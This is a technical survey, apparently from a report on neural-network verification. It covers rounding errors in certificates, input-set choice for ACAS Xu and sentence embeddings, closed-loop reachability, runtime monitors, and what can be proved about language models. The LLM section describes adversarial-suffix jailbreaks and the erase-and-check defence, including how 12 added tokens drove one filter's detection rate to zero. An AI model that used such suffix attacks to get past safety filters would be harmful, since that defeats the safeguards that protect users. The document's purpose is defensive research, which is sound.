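The extra measurements come from running the network in double precision, where rounding errors are far smaller. They help determine the exact margin and the size of the values inside the network. Neither quantity depends on the order in which the deployed network adds numbers, so the certificate still covers every order.

CIFAR-10 loses the most because the rounding bound grows with the length of the whole input vector, while the certified distance stays small. A typical CIFAR-10 input is 207 times as long as the certified distance, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers. The certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of up to about three minutes.

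The method is much less useful at lower precision. The 16-bit half-precision format keeps only 11 significant bits, so for a sum of 3,072 terms the formula allows an error about 3.5 times the sum of the absolute values. Murray's certifier could not certify any inputs in this format. Real errors may be far smaller, since many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in single precision. Murray suggests modelling that arithmetic in future work.

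Murray's machine-checked proof covers only addition from left to right, although the textbook error bound holds for any order of addition. The Python program that issues the certificates is not formally verified, and the theory leaves out many GPU-specific kernels. Murray ran the networks with a simple program on a processor because TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, replaces the smallest single-precision numbers with zero. He has extended the theory to cover that behaviour but has not yet checked the extension by machine.

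### Verifiers that model floating-point arithmetic

Murray compared his certifier with GPUPoly, part of the ERAN verifier, which propagates bounds through the network and allows for rounding at each product. GPUPoly's single-precision analysis, as released, verified at most 0.02% of test images on four of five image networks. Murray also tried a version that deliberately undercounted rounding errors, but it still verified only 3.00% of images on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.26% with exact arithmetic. In a deep network, the small allowances for each product build up from layer to layer, much as interval bounds widen.

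Mixed-integer programming can also account for rounding. Shifu Yang and colleagues built FMIPVerify in 2024, which does this by using intervals within the integer program. According to Murray, they evaluated it on images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels and on networks about a tenth the size of his.

Engineers can also translate the network into C and give the code to a general program verifier. The verifier then analyses the deployed order of operations directly, provided the product runs that code and the compiler doesn't change that order. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight such tools on 912 problems, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. None proved more than 76 properties. ESBMC, in its basic configuration, gave no wrong answers but settled only 162 problems. CBMC got 371 right but reported false alarms on 121. PeSCo gave at least 10 false proofs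 in every configuration, which is more serious than raising false alarms.

Newer tools may do better. Tsao and Talbot propose a GPU solver with sound floating-point intervals in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. In February 2026, Szász presented two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, which he says can handle any order of addition and bound the effects his group had exploited. He was still preparing that work for publication, so an assessor cannot yet rely on it.

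### Integer arithmetic and fixed orders

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the ordering problem by storing numbers as integers with an agreed scale. Integer addition is exact unless the total overflows, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 2¹⁴ in magnitude, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 131,000 such products without overflowing.

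A verifier still has to model the rounding between layers. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas) encodes a fixed-point network bit for bit as a mixed-integer program, which can express rounding directly. For example, dropping the last four binary digits of an integer v means finding an integer k such that 16k ≤ v ≤ 16k + 15.

Quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, can change the labels the network assigns even if training took it into account, so the certificate has to be for the resulting integer network. CoMPAQt, an algorithm presented at SPLASH (2025), computes an upper limit on how confident a classification can be when the original and quantised networks disagree. A deployed correction system can accept answers with confidence above that limit and handle the rest separately.

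Many quantised language models store their weights as small integers but convert them back to floating-point numbers before adding, so their arithmetic isn't all integer. The only kernel that gave Cankaya different results from run to run worked this way.

Operators can also fix the order of floating-point addition by using batch-invariant kernels, which keep the same order however many requests arrive together. *DiFR* (2025) notes that these kernels give identical results only if the model, software and device also stay the same. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one set of them, while DeepSeek claims that its own kernels add very little overhead.

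How much a fixed order of addition slows a calculation depends on the hardware. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) timed programs that added about 4.2 million double-precision numbers. The difference in time between a fixed-order method and a faster one without a fixed order was less than 0.2% on an NVIDIA V100, but reached 7.8% on the newer GH200. *LLM-42* is designed to avoid slowing every calculation by generating text quickly and then checking it in a reproducible way.

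Adding terms in a fixed order makes the rounding error repeatable but doesn't remove it. A fixed order helps verification if the verifier analyses the same order and number format, because careful interval bounds then contain the deployed result. Exact accumulation keeps every digit of the running total and rounds once at the end. As *CertiSum* (2026) explains, the same terms then give the same result in any order. For a sum of 1,000 terms, exact accumulation lowers the error limit from about 6 × 10⁻⁵ of the sum of the absolute values to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the total itself.

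An auditor may also want evidence that the operator used the promised hardware and software. Cankaya wrote a CPU program that reproduces, bit for bit, the calculations a language model performs on several kinds of NVIDIA GPU. He validated it on a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. If the program's results match the operator's exactly, the auditor has strong evidence of which hardware and software produced that output, but the match does not bound what the model will do on other inputs.

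### Rounding in randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) constructs a simple classifier for which this method issues false certificates. In exact arithmetic, noise can turn either of two nearby images into the same noisy copy. A computer rounds the sum of the image and the noise, so some noisy copies may be possible for only one of the images. A classifier could use the last digits of the rounded values to tell the two images apart, although the proof behind the certificates assumes that the noise hides the difference.

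Voráček and Hein also point out that the procedure assumes the classifier always gives the same input the same label. Their example is a program that returns 0 on its first million calls and 1 afterwards. Certifying one image with 100,100 noisy copies would give a unanimous vote for 0, but the certificate would be worthless after the millionth call.

Their repair relies on image pixels taking only a limited set of values, which lets a program draw the noise from a matching set and add it exactly. They found that the sound certificates were very similar to the old ones, so an assessor has good reason to insist on the repair for ordinary image classifiers.

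Rounding can also make the certified radius too large. Murray describes a 2024 attack by Jiankai Jin, Olga Ohrimenko and Benjamin Rubinstein, who found adversarial examples at distances between the true certified radius and the slightly larger one that a program had computed. Interval arithmetic fixes this by rounding the radius down at each step of the calculation.

### What to verify again after a change

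Products change after certification, and the amount of work to repeat depends on which premise has changed.

| Change | Certificate for exact arithmetic | Rounding bound | Tests and sampling results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size or library version | Still valid | Still valid if it covers any order and the rounding rules are the same | Compare outputs on a sample |
| New processor, same number format | Still valid | Check the new processor's rounding rules | Compare outputs, especially where margins are small |
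| Lower precision | Valid only if the new format represents the weights exactly | Compute again | Repeat |
| Pruning or quantisation | Void, unless someone bounds the change in the outputs | Compute again | Repeat |
| Fine-tuning | Void, unless someone bounds the change in the outputs | Compute again | Start again, with data that played no part in the tuning |

Differential verification can save some of this work by bounding how far two versions of a network can differ over a set of inputs. If the old network has a proved margin of 0.4 and no score can differ by more than 0.1 between the versions, the new margin is at least 0.2. Murray notes that these methods usually assume exact arithmetic for both versions, so the assessor still has to compare the 0.2 with a bound on the new network's rounding error. After heavy fine-tuning, the two versions may differ too much for this to work.

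Repeating a verification from scratch can take minutes or more than a week. Murray's figures imply that his certifier could process the whole CIFAR-10 test set again in under two minutes. One of the more precise verification runs described earlier took 208 hours for a different CIFAR-10 network. A developer who updates a network every week could rerun Murray's certifier each time, but would need more than one machine to keep up with the 208-hour verification.

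The rounding bound can also help detect changes that nobody reported. An assessor can run the same inputs through the verified copy and the deployed product. If the outputs differ by more than the combined rounding bound for the two runs, something else has changed, such as the weights, the exported file or the preparation of the inputs. Small changes will go undetected if the bound is loose, so the assessor should also compare the weight files byte by byte.

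## Checking that the proved property means the system is safe

A certificate can be correct, tight and valid for the deployed network and still provide little evidence that the system is safe. The property's input set may leave out situations the system will encounter, or harm may occur even when the property's output condition holds. No verifier can detect either fault, because both depend on facts outside the network.

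### Choosing the input set

The usual set for images contains every version of an image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most 8/255 of its range. This set is easy to define and suits an attacker who can alter an image file slightly, but it poorly describes the changes caused by weather, lighting or movement. If a camera moves just enough to shift the picture by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a white road line can go from nearly black to nearly white, about 30 times the permitted change. Brightening the whole picture by ten levels out of 255 also takes it outside the set.

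Camera motion is closer to what a vehicle experiences. The set of possible camera positions and directions has only six dimensions. But each pixel depends on them in a complicated way, because objects come into view from behind others as the camera moves. In 2022, Hanjiang Hu and colleagues applied randomised smoothing to the camera's position instead of to the pixels. Their method needs a detailed three-dimensional record of the scene, and the certificate covers only that scene.

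A generative network can define a broader set of images to verify. It turns a short list of numbers into an image, so engineers can connect it to the network under test and verify the combination over a range of values for each number. In VNN-COMP's cGAN benchmark, one number sets the distance to the car ahead and four others vary the rest of the image. Such a set can include changes in lighting and shape that no pixel box could contain, but the guarantee covers only images that the generator can make.

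### Boxes in a sentence-embedding space

Text can't be varied by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so the safeNLP benchmark uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent sentences. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark's developers reworded each sentence by altering its characters and words and by having Vicuna, an open chatbot, rephrase it. The model Sentence-BERT then embedded the results in 30 dimensions. The input set is the smallest box containing the embeddings of all of one sentence's rewordings, and the property is that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

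A proof about this box may not cover the sentences people write. Most points in the box correspond to no sentence, and a new wording of the same question may fall outside it. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap and measure it on two tasks: recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and recognising medical questions. They generated 144,500 rewordings for the first task and 11,209 for the second, then counted how many fell inside the boxes.

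| Boxes | Task | Proved, ordinary training | Proved, after training on such boxes | Rewordings inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cubes around each sentence | Machine identity | 88.67% | 98.22% | 1.95% |
| Tiny cubes around each sentence | Medical | 97.86% | 99.60% | 0.09% |
| Boxes around rewordings | Machine identity | 11.69% | 45.12% | 47.67% |
| Boxes around rewordings | Medical | 61.57% | 82.24% | 28.74% |

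For the medical task, the tiny cubes contain only 10 of the 11,209 rewordings, but they look excellent if a developer reports only the share of boxes proved.

The last column counts every box, including those whose proof failed. If the proved boxes contain their proportional share of rewordings, a proof covers about 22% of the rewordings for machine identity and 24% for medical questions, even after the special training. Coverage in use is probably lower, because the test rewordings were made from the same original sentences as the boxes, with similar kinds of edits, and a real user's question may resemble none of them. Casadio and colleagues find 47.67% encouraging because the boxes fill only a tiny fraction of the space. That is fair for a research result, but a company could not tell its users that the classifier's answers are proved correct.

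A box can also contain sentences that belong outside it. Vicuna reworded "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about identity. Two people checked a sample of Vicuna's rewordings for this task, and one thought that 78% still deserved the original label, while the other thought 70% did. If the box represents questions that a filter must catch, the filter will needlessly refuse any harmless sentence inside it. A dangerous question in a box meant for harmless ones could pass the filter even though the certificate is valid.

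The proof also doesn't cover the embedding model. The smallest one that Casadio and colleagues used has 22 million parameters, about 5,000 times as many as the classifier. Replacing the embedding model would move every sentence to a new point, so the old boxes would no longer represent the sentences they were built from.

### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

The 45 ACAS Xu networks show what can go wrong with the output condition. The system's designers first computed a large table of advice for an unmanned aircraft, the "ownship", that meets an intruder, and the networks later compressed that table by a factor of about 1,000. Each network covers one of five previous advisories and one of nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Its inputs are the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and it scores five options: a strong or weak turn to either side,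 or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on four. Properties 3 and 4 forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead at close range, and Reluplex proved each for 42 networks. It found counterexamples to property 2 on 35 networks. The other six properties each concerned one network. Reluplex proved four of them, refuted one and timed out on one.

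Property 3 seems the most relevant to safety, since it covers an intruder flying towards the ownship. Its input set contains only distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The aircraft therefore approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or faster. A near mid-air collision occurs if they come within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude. Starting 1,800 feet apart, they reach that distance in at most 0.67 seconds, during which a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the ownship only about 12 feet sideways.

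If the aircraft are at the same altitude, every encounter in this set ends in a near collision, whatever the network advises. The property is a reasonable sanity check, but a network that didn't respond to any intruder until it was 1,800 feet away would satisfy it. Violating a property also doesn't necessarily make a network dangerous. A network that violates property 2 gives "clear of conflict" the worst score when the intruder is far away and slow, which may lead only to an unnecessary turn.

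### From single decisions to flight paths

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They made the task easy for the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows advice immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They still found collisions, which show step by step why properties of single decisions do not add up to a safe flight:

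1. A property covers one run of one network, on inputs in its set. A flight involves a new run every second, mostly on inputs that none of the ten properties covers.
2. Good advice can come too late. In one encounter, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within its range of 60,760 feet, but the ownship is too slow to get clear.
3. Each piece of advice changes the next input and determines which network runs next. In a 159-second encounter, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π, two numbers for the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.
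4. A series of turns can create a danger that did not exist. In another encounter, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system steers it back into it.

Bak and Tran searched for encounters that end in a collision by working backwards from the collision. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks, so that the advice is the same throughout each grid cell. They divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 groups and computed which states could have led to each group one second earlier, keeping only those in which the networks would have given the necessary advice. Repeating this step either leaves no earlier states, which proves that the group is unreachable, or leads back to a valid starting point outside the system's range. The search usually found a collision in under a minute. When they replayed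 such encounters on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still collided.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. This proof has limited practical value. It doesn't cover the original networks, and the speeds it covers start at about 680 miles per hour, which is faster than airliners usually fly. It also checks for collisions only once a second, but two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second. Bak and Tran say they could extend the method to cover the time between checks.

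Random simulation was much worse than the backward search at finding the extreme cases. For aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. In 150 million encounters, the fastest ownship to collide was flying at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. A tester relying on the simulations might have concluded that the system was safe above 500 feet per second. These results concern an early prototype, so they are not evidence about the original table or later versions of ACAS Xu.

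### Closed-loop reachability

Most tools for such systems work forwards. Closed-loop reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can reach, in four steps:

1. Start with the set of possible initial states.
2. Bound the network's output over that set.
3. Use the equations of motion to bound every state the system can pass through before the network next runs.
4. Check that none of these states is unsafe, then repeat from step 2.

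For example, let x be a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane. At each step the network outputs a correction u, and the car's new position is x + u. Suppose the car starts within 1 metre of the centre, and a verifier has proved that u is always within 0.05 of −0.5x.

If the tool bounds x and u separately, x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.55 and 0.55, so the new position could be up to 1.55 metres from the centre. After ten steps the bound is about 63 metres. If the tool tracks how u depends on x, the new position is within 0.05 metres of 0.5x, and after ten steps the bound is about 0.1 metres. Both bounds are sound, but the first is too loose to be useful. Bounding x and u separately loses more precision here than in a single run of a network because the error from each step carries into the next.

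Even the tight bound covers only ten steps. It also depends on the equation x + u, which somebody has to check against the car.

### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

Some certificates have no time limit. A barrier certificate is a function B that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. It must meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
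- If B(x) ≤ 0 now, then B is also at most 0 at the next step.

Together, these conditions ensure that the system never becomes unsafe. If the car is unsafe at 2 metres or more from the centre, B(x) = |x| − 1 satisfies them, because a car within 1 metre of the centre is within 0.55 metres of it at the next step.

A Lyapunov function V proves that the system approaches a target. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease at each step from every other state in some region. The system must also stay in that region. For continuous motion, V's rate of change along the system's path must be negative. In the example, V(x) = |x| falls whenever the car is more than 0.1 metres from the centre, but closer than that, the network's error of up to 0.05 may prevent V from falling. The proof therefore shows only that the car settles to within about 0.1 metres of the centre.

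Designers often train a second network to serve as V or B, and a verifier checks the conditions over a box of states. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team halved its running time on control problems that consisted of such checks. If training fails to find a suitable function, the system may still be safe.

Both certificates depend on the model of the dynamics as much as reachability does. If the real steering is five times as strong as the model assumes, the new position is roughly x − 2.5x, or −1.5x. A car that starts 1 metre from the centre swings to 1.5 metres on the other side and then back to 2.25 metres, which is unsafe. The certificate is still valid for the model. A more careful designer would prove the conditions for a range of steering strengths. If the strength is 0.8 to 1.2 times the assumed value, a car within 1 metre of the centre will be within 0.64 metres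 at the next step. Road tests would then have to show that the real strength stays in that range when the car is heavily loaded or its tyres are worn.

### Results from the 2026 ARCH competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of a friendly competition between four tools on 12 benchmarks, all with neural networks as controllers. Each controller has at most 1,000 neurons and 5 hidden layers, with up to 12 inputs and 6 outputs. The table shows a selection.

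| Benchmark | Controller | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 seconds | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Navigation around an obstacle | 2 hidden layers of 64 neurons | 6 seconds | CORA took 412 seconds for an ordinary controller and 2.3 for one trained to be robust |
| Quadrotor | 3 hidden layers of 64 neurons | 5 seconds | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
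| Spacecraft docking | 2 hidden layers of 256 neurons | 40 seconds | No tool proved it |

The docking controller behaved well in simulations, but CORA's reachable set grew until it was useless, as in the lane example. JuliaReach could prove the property only after halving the range of initial speeds. On the quadrotor, JuliaReach succeeded only when each initial range was a hundredth of its full width. CORA proved the property for a pole-balancing benchmark with each of four ranges cut to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. Results on the 12 benchmarks hardly changed from 2025, apart from shorter running times for JuliaReach.

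Even the full input sets can be narrow. The cruise-control benchmark covers one braking manoeuvre, in which the following car starts at between 30 and 30.2 metres per second. An engineer would need to cover many more speeds, gaps and manoeuvres before calling the controller safe.

The competition also shows how much a verdict can depend on the model. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum to the required position in time, but the fourth, immrax, found that it does not. The immrax developers had modelled the controller as acting continuously, whereas the others followed the benchmark and updated it every 0.05 seconds, so both results can be correct for the models used.

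In the VerticalCAS benchmark, a system related to ACAS Xu advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can follow the advice with different accelerations. For one initial vertical speed, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a near collision if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that takes the aircraft closer to the intruder. An assessor would need evidence about how pilots respond before relying on the safety proof.

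### A generative network in place of the camera

None of these benchmarks uses a camera, because no simple equation turns an aircraft's position into the picture its camera would take. In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues addressed this problem for a network that steers an aircraft along a runway from camera images. They trained a generative network to produce the runway picture for a given position and heading, with a few extra inputs for other variation. They then joined it to the controller to form one network with few inputs, which existing closed-loop tools could analyse. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre, provided that the generator can produce every image the camera takes.

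The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to any camera pictures that the generator misses. If the generator also produces pictures that no camera would take, the proof has to cover unnecessary cases and may fail, but a successful proof remains valid. Recall, the share of real pictures that the generator can reproduce, therefore matters more than how realistic its pictures look. Katz and colleagues proposed a way to measure recall.

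An assessor can estimate recall with pictures not used in training. For each picture, a program sets the generator's position and heading inputs to the known values, then searches the other inputs for the generated image closest to the picture. The match will rarely be exact, so the proof should also cover pixel changes as large as the differences the test accepts.

Even high recall may not be enough. If the generator misses 3% of pictures and the camera takes one each second, the generator has only a 16% chance of covering all 60 pictures from a minute of taxiing, assuming independent misses. In practice, the misses would probably cluster, so that most runs are fully covered and a run on a wet runway is hardly covered at all. Katz and colleagues took their pictures from a flight simulator, so high recall on them is no evidence that the generator covers pictures taken in low sun or through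 a dirty lens on a real aircraft.

### Monitoring the assumptions in use

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a proof's assumptions while the system operates and switches control to a fallback if an assumption fails. The simplest monitor checks whether the measured state is in the set of states the proof covers. For the rounded ACAS Xu system, it would check whether the ownship's speed is within the proved range of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Most drones fly slower than that, so the monitor would raise an alarm throughout their flights.

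A monitor can also check the model of the dynamics. In the lane example, it would add the correction u to the last position and compare the result with the next measurement. If the steering were five times too strong, a correction of −0.5 metres would move the car by −2.5 metres, and the monitor would detect the mismatch after one step. By then, a car that started 1 metre from the centre would be 1.5 metres from it on the other side.

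Images are harder to monitor, because there is no exact test of whether a picture resembles those the proof covers. Developers usually score how unusual each picture is and reject those above a threshold. If the monitor checks one picture a second and wrongly rejects 0.1% of normal ones, it gives about 3.6 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets through more pictures that the proof doesn't cover.

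Some failures don't show up in the data a monitor checks. If a sensor reports a plausible but wrong distance, a monitor that reads the same sensor will accept it, so the monitor needs an independent measurement. Similarly, a sentence's embedding can fall inside a box where the classifier is proved to output one class, even though the sentence belongs to another. Every check on the embedding then succeeds and the certificate is valid, but the classifier's answer is wrong.

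Assumptions about the future are also a problem, because a monitor can detect an intruder's turn only after it happens. At a closing speed of 1,940 feet per second, each second of delay reduces the separation by 1,940 feet. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback controller while that controller can still avoid a collision. One way to ensure this is to find a barrier certificate for the fallback controller and switch before the system leaves the states the certificate covers. The certificate needs its own model of the dynamics, with enough allowance for the intruder's turns and the delay in detecting them.

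## What can be proved about large language models

The controllers in the ARCH competition have at most 12 inputs, and engineers can write equations for what happens after each output. A large language model takes text of almost any length, and no equation describes what a reader will do with the reply. Researchers have still proved some properties of language models, but these properties are much narrower than "this model is safe".

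### What stands in the way

Language models are transformers, and verifiers have so far handled only tiny ones. The transformers in VNN-COMP's ViT benchmark have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and the property to be proved is that small pixel changes never alter an image's label. Outside the competition, DeepT, a verifier published by Gregory Bonaert and colleagues in 2021, certified sentiment classifiers with up to 12 narrow layers against small changes to the embedding of one word. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters, more than 900,000 times as many as the largest of the ViT networks.

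Besides their size, transformers are hard to verify because of their attention layers, which set how much each token draws on the others. These layers multiply numbers computed from one token by numbers computed from another, then turn the results into weights with an exponential function. A verifier can split a ReLU into exactly linear pieces, but a product of two quantities that both depend on the input stays curved however often it is split. Bounding the two factors separately also loses precision. For example, if a lies between −1 and 1, a × a is never negative, but separate bounds allow −1.

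Normalisation layers divide a list of values by a measure of their spread, such as the standard deviation. Suppose a value lies between −1 and 1 and the verifier can prove only that the spread is at least 0.01. If it bounds the value and the spread separately, it can prove only that the result lies between −100 and 100, even if the network never produces anything above 2.

The embedding gap described earlier also applies to prompts, and replies are even harder to verify. The network runs 500 times to produce a 500-token reply, adding each chosen token to the input for the next run. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10²³⁴⁹ possible replies of that length.

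Even a verifier that could handle all this would need a property to prove. It is easy to write a program that checks whether a reply contains a ten-digit number, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether a reply would help someone build a weapon. The same paragraph of chemistry can help one reader with homework and give another the step they were missing. Researchers therefore substitute a property that a computer can check, and an assessor has to ask how much of the original concern it covers.

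### Certificates for prompts

An attacker can sometimes get a harmful answer by adding a string of apparent nonsense to a request that the model would otherwise refuse. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, cite an automated attack of this kind that succeeded up to 84% of the time on models such as GPT-3.5. Their defence, erase-and-check, puts a filter in front of the model:

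1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt P, one of the shortened versions that the procedure checks is P itself. So if the filter flags P, the procedure blocks P with every such ending. This proof covers even endings that nobody has thought of, and it doesn't require testing any of them.

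The certified detection rate therefore equals the filter's own detection rate. With Meta's Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues detected 92% of 520 harmful prompts from a collection called AdvBench, so the certified rate is also 92%. They also trained and validated a smaller classifier, DistilBERT, on 400 of these prompts, and it detected all of the remaining 120. By the zero-failure rule, its miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5% at 95% confidence, and that bound applies only to prompts that resemble AdvBench.

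Rewording, translating or splitting up a request creates a new P, and the certificate is useful only if the filter recognises the new P too. The certificate also covers only the decision to block, not the model's output. Vassilev claims that every finite set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt. This doesn't conflict with the certificate, which applies only when the attacker's additions stay within a set limit.

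The certificate is useful within that limit. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the DistilBERT filter on its own, 12 added tokens reduced its detection rate to zero. Erase-and-check would still catch every prompt that the filter recognises in its original form.

The method adds computation and false alarms, and the amount of each depends on where the attacker may put the added tokens. The table shows how many shortened versions a 100-token prompt has when d is 20.

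| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,810 |
| Scattered anywhere | More than 5 × 10²⁰ |

With DistilBERT on one GPU, defending against two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt, four took 4.59 seconds and six took 28.11 seconds. The time grows so quickly that defending against 20 is impractical.

False alarms arise because a harmless prompt can contain a harmful-looking piece. "How do I kill a process in Linux?" becomes "How do I kill" after a few deletions. If the filter had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each version, it would block about 2% of harmless prompts when checking 20 versions and 84% when checking 1,810. In practice the errors are far from independent. Kumar and colleagues had also trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts, and it passed 98.3% of harmless prompts even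 when allowing for a block of 30 tokens anywhere in the prompt. However, ChatGPT wrote those harmless prompts, and real users may ask questions like the Linux one more often.

One shortcut, checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions, caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each. It has no certificate, because it may skip the version that would reveal the attack.

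### Bounds on the probability of a reply

A bound on a model's output needs a formal constraint, such as the rule about ten-digit numbers. For one prompt, a tester can sample replies and apply the zero-failure rule, which limits the probability of a violation at a stated level of confidence. A deterministic verifier can give a limit that holds with certainty, because a language model computes the probability of every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the exact probability of that reply.

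Suppose a rule forbids digits in replies. The model begins with "No" with probability 0.7, with "Call" with probability 0.2 and with something else with probability 0.1. After "No", it stops with probability 0.9, so finished replies that obey the rule account for 0.63 of the total probability. After "Call", it writes a digit with probability 0.95, so replies that break the rule account for 0.19. The verifier has not yet explored the remaining 0.18. The probability of obeying the rule is therefore certain to lie between 0.63 and 0.81.

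Each further step can only narrow the range, and it makes sense to extend the most probable unfinished reply next. BEAVER, a deterministic verifier that Suresh and colleagues released in December 2025, works roughly this way for rules that a reply can no longer satisfy once it has broken them. These include a ban on digits but not a requirement to mention a doctor, because the doctor might appear in the last sentence.

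The method works poorly for long replies. If the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step, the reply made of those tokens has a probability of 12% at 20 tokens and about 10⁻²³ at 500. The verifier could explore billions of long replies and still leave almost all the probability unexplored, so the proved range would run from nearly 0 to nearly 1 unless violations tend to happen early. The bound also applies only to one prompt and to the numerical environment in which the verifier computed the probabilities, since a different batch size can change them slightly.

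A developer may not need a bound for a rule this simple, because the program that picks each token can exclude digits, much like the layer that clips steering commands. Computing the probability is more useful for learning how a model behaves when nobody enforces the rule, for example to compare two models or find prompts that put private data at risk.

### Proofs that use an account of the mechanism

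Erase-and-check and BEAVER use only the labels or probabilities that a network returns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to work out from the weights which algorithm a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of this kind to shorten proofs about a model's accuracy.

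They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention layer, no normalisation and about 8,300 parameters. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run each model on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% across the models, and counts as a proof, though a long one. Each number added to the list multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64.

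Gross and colleagues examined the models' internals and found that they give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the list is 50, 40, 40 and 40, practically all the attention goes to 50. If it is 50, 49, 49 and 49, only about 53% does, so errors could occur when other numbers are close to the largest.

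The simplest proof based on this account uses the facts that the order of the numbers hardly matters and that attention is a weighted average. If the model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the mixed sequences between them, so the proof needs to check fewer than a million cases. More aggressive proofs group together all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst one every time, or replace a large table of weights with a simple pattern plus a bounded error. The table shows some of the 102 proof strategies, with estimated operations rounded to a power of 2 and accuracy bounds averaged over the 151 models.

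| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Group the numbers and simplify two tables of weights | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error | 2²² | 0.0003% |

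By these estimates, the second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the bound by 25 more points. The last bound, 0.0003%, is vacuous in practice because it corresponds to only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

The trick that raises the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% reduces the error that comes from bounding the parts of a sum separately, as interval arithmetic does. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of f + g, where f = y, g = −y and y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but minimising each part separately and adding the results gives −10. The trick moves the part of g that depends on y into f before minimising, which here gives the exact answer.

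A wrong explanation of the mechanism can lower the bound but cannot make it false, because the mathematical part of each proof shows that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy for any weights in this design. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should give a tight bound from little computation. Gross and colleagues found some support for this in proofs that assumed a table of weights followed a single pattern. Models that fitted the pattern more closely tended to get tighter bounds.

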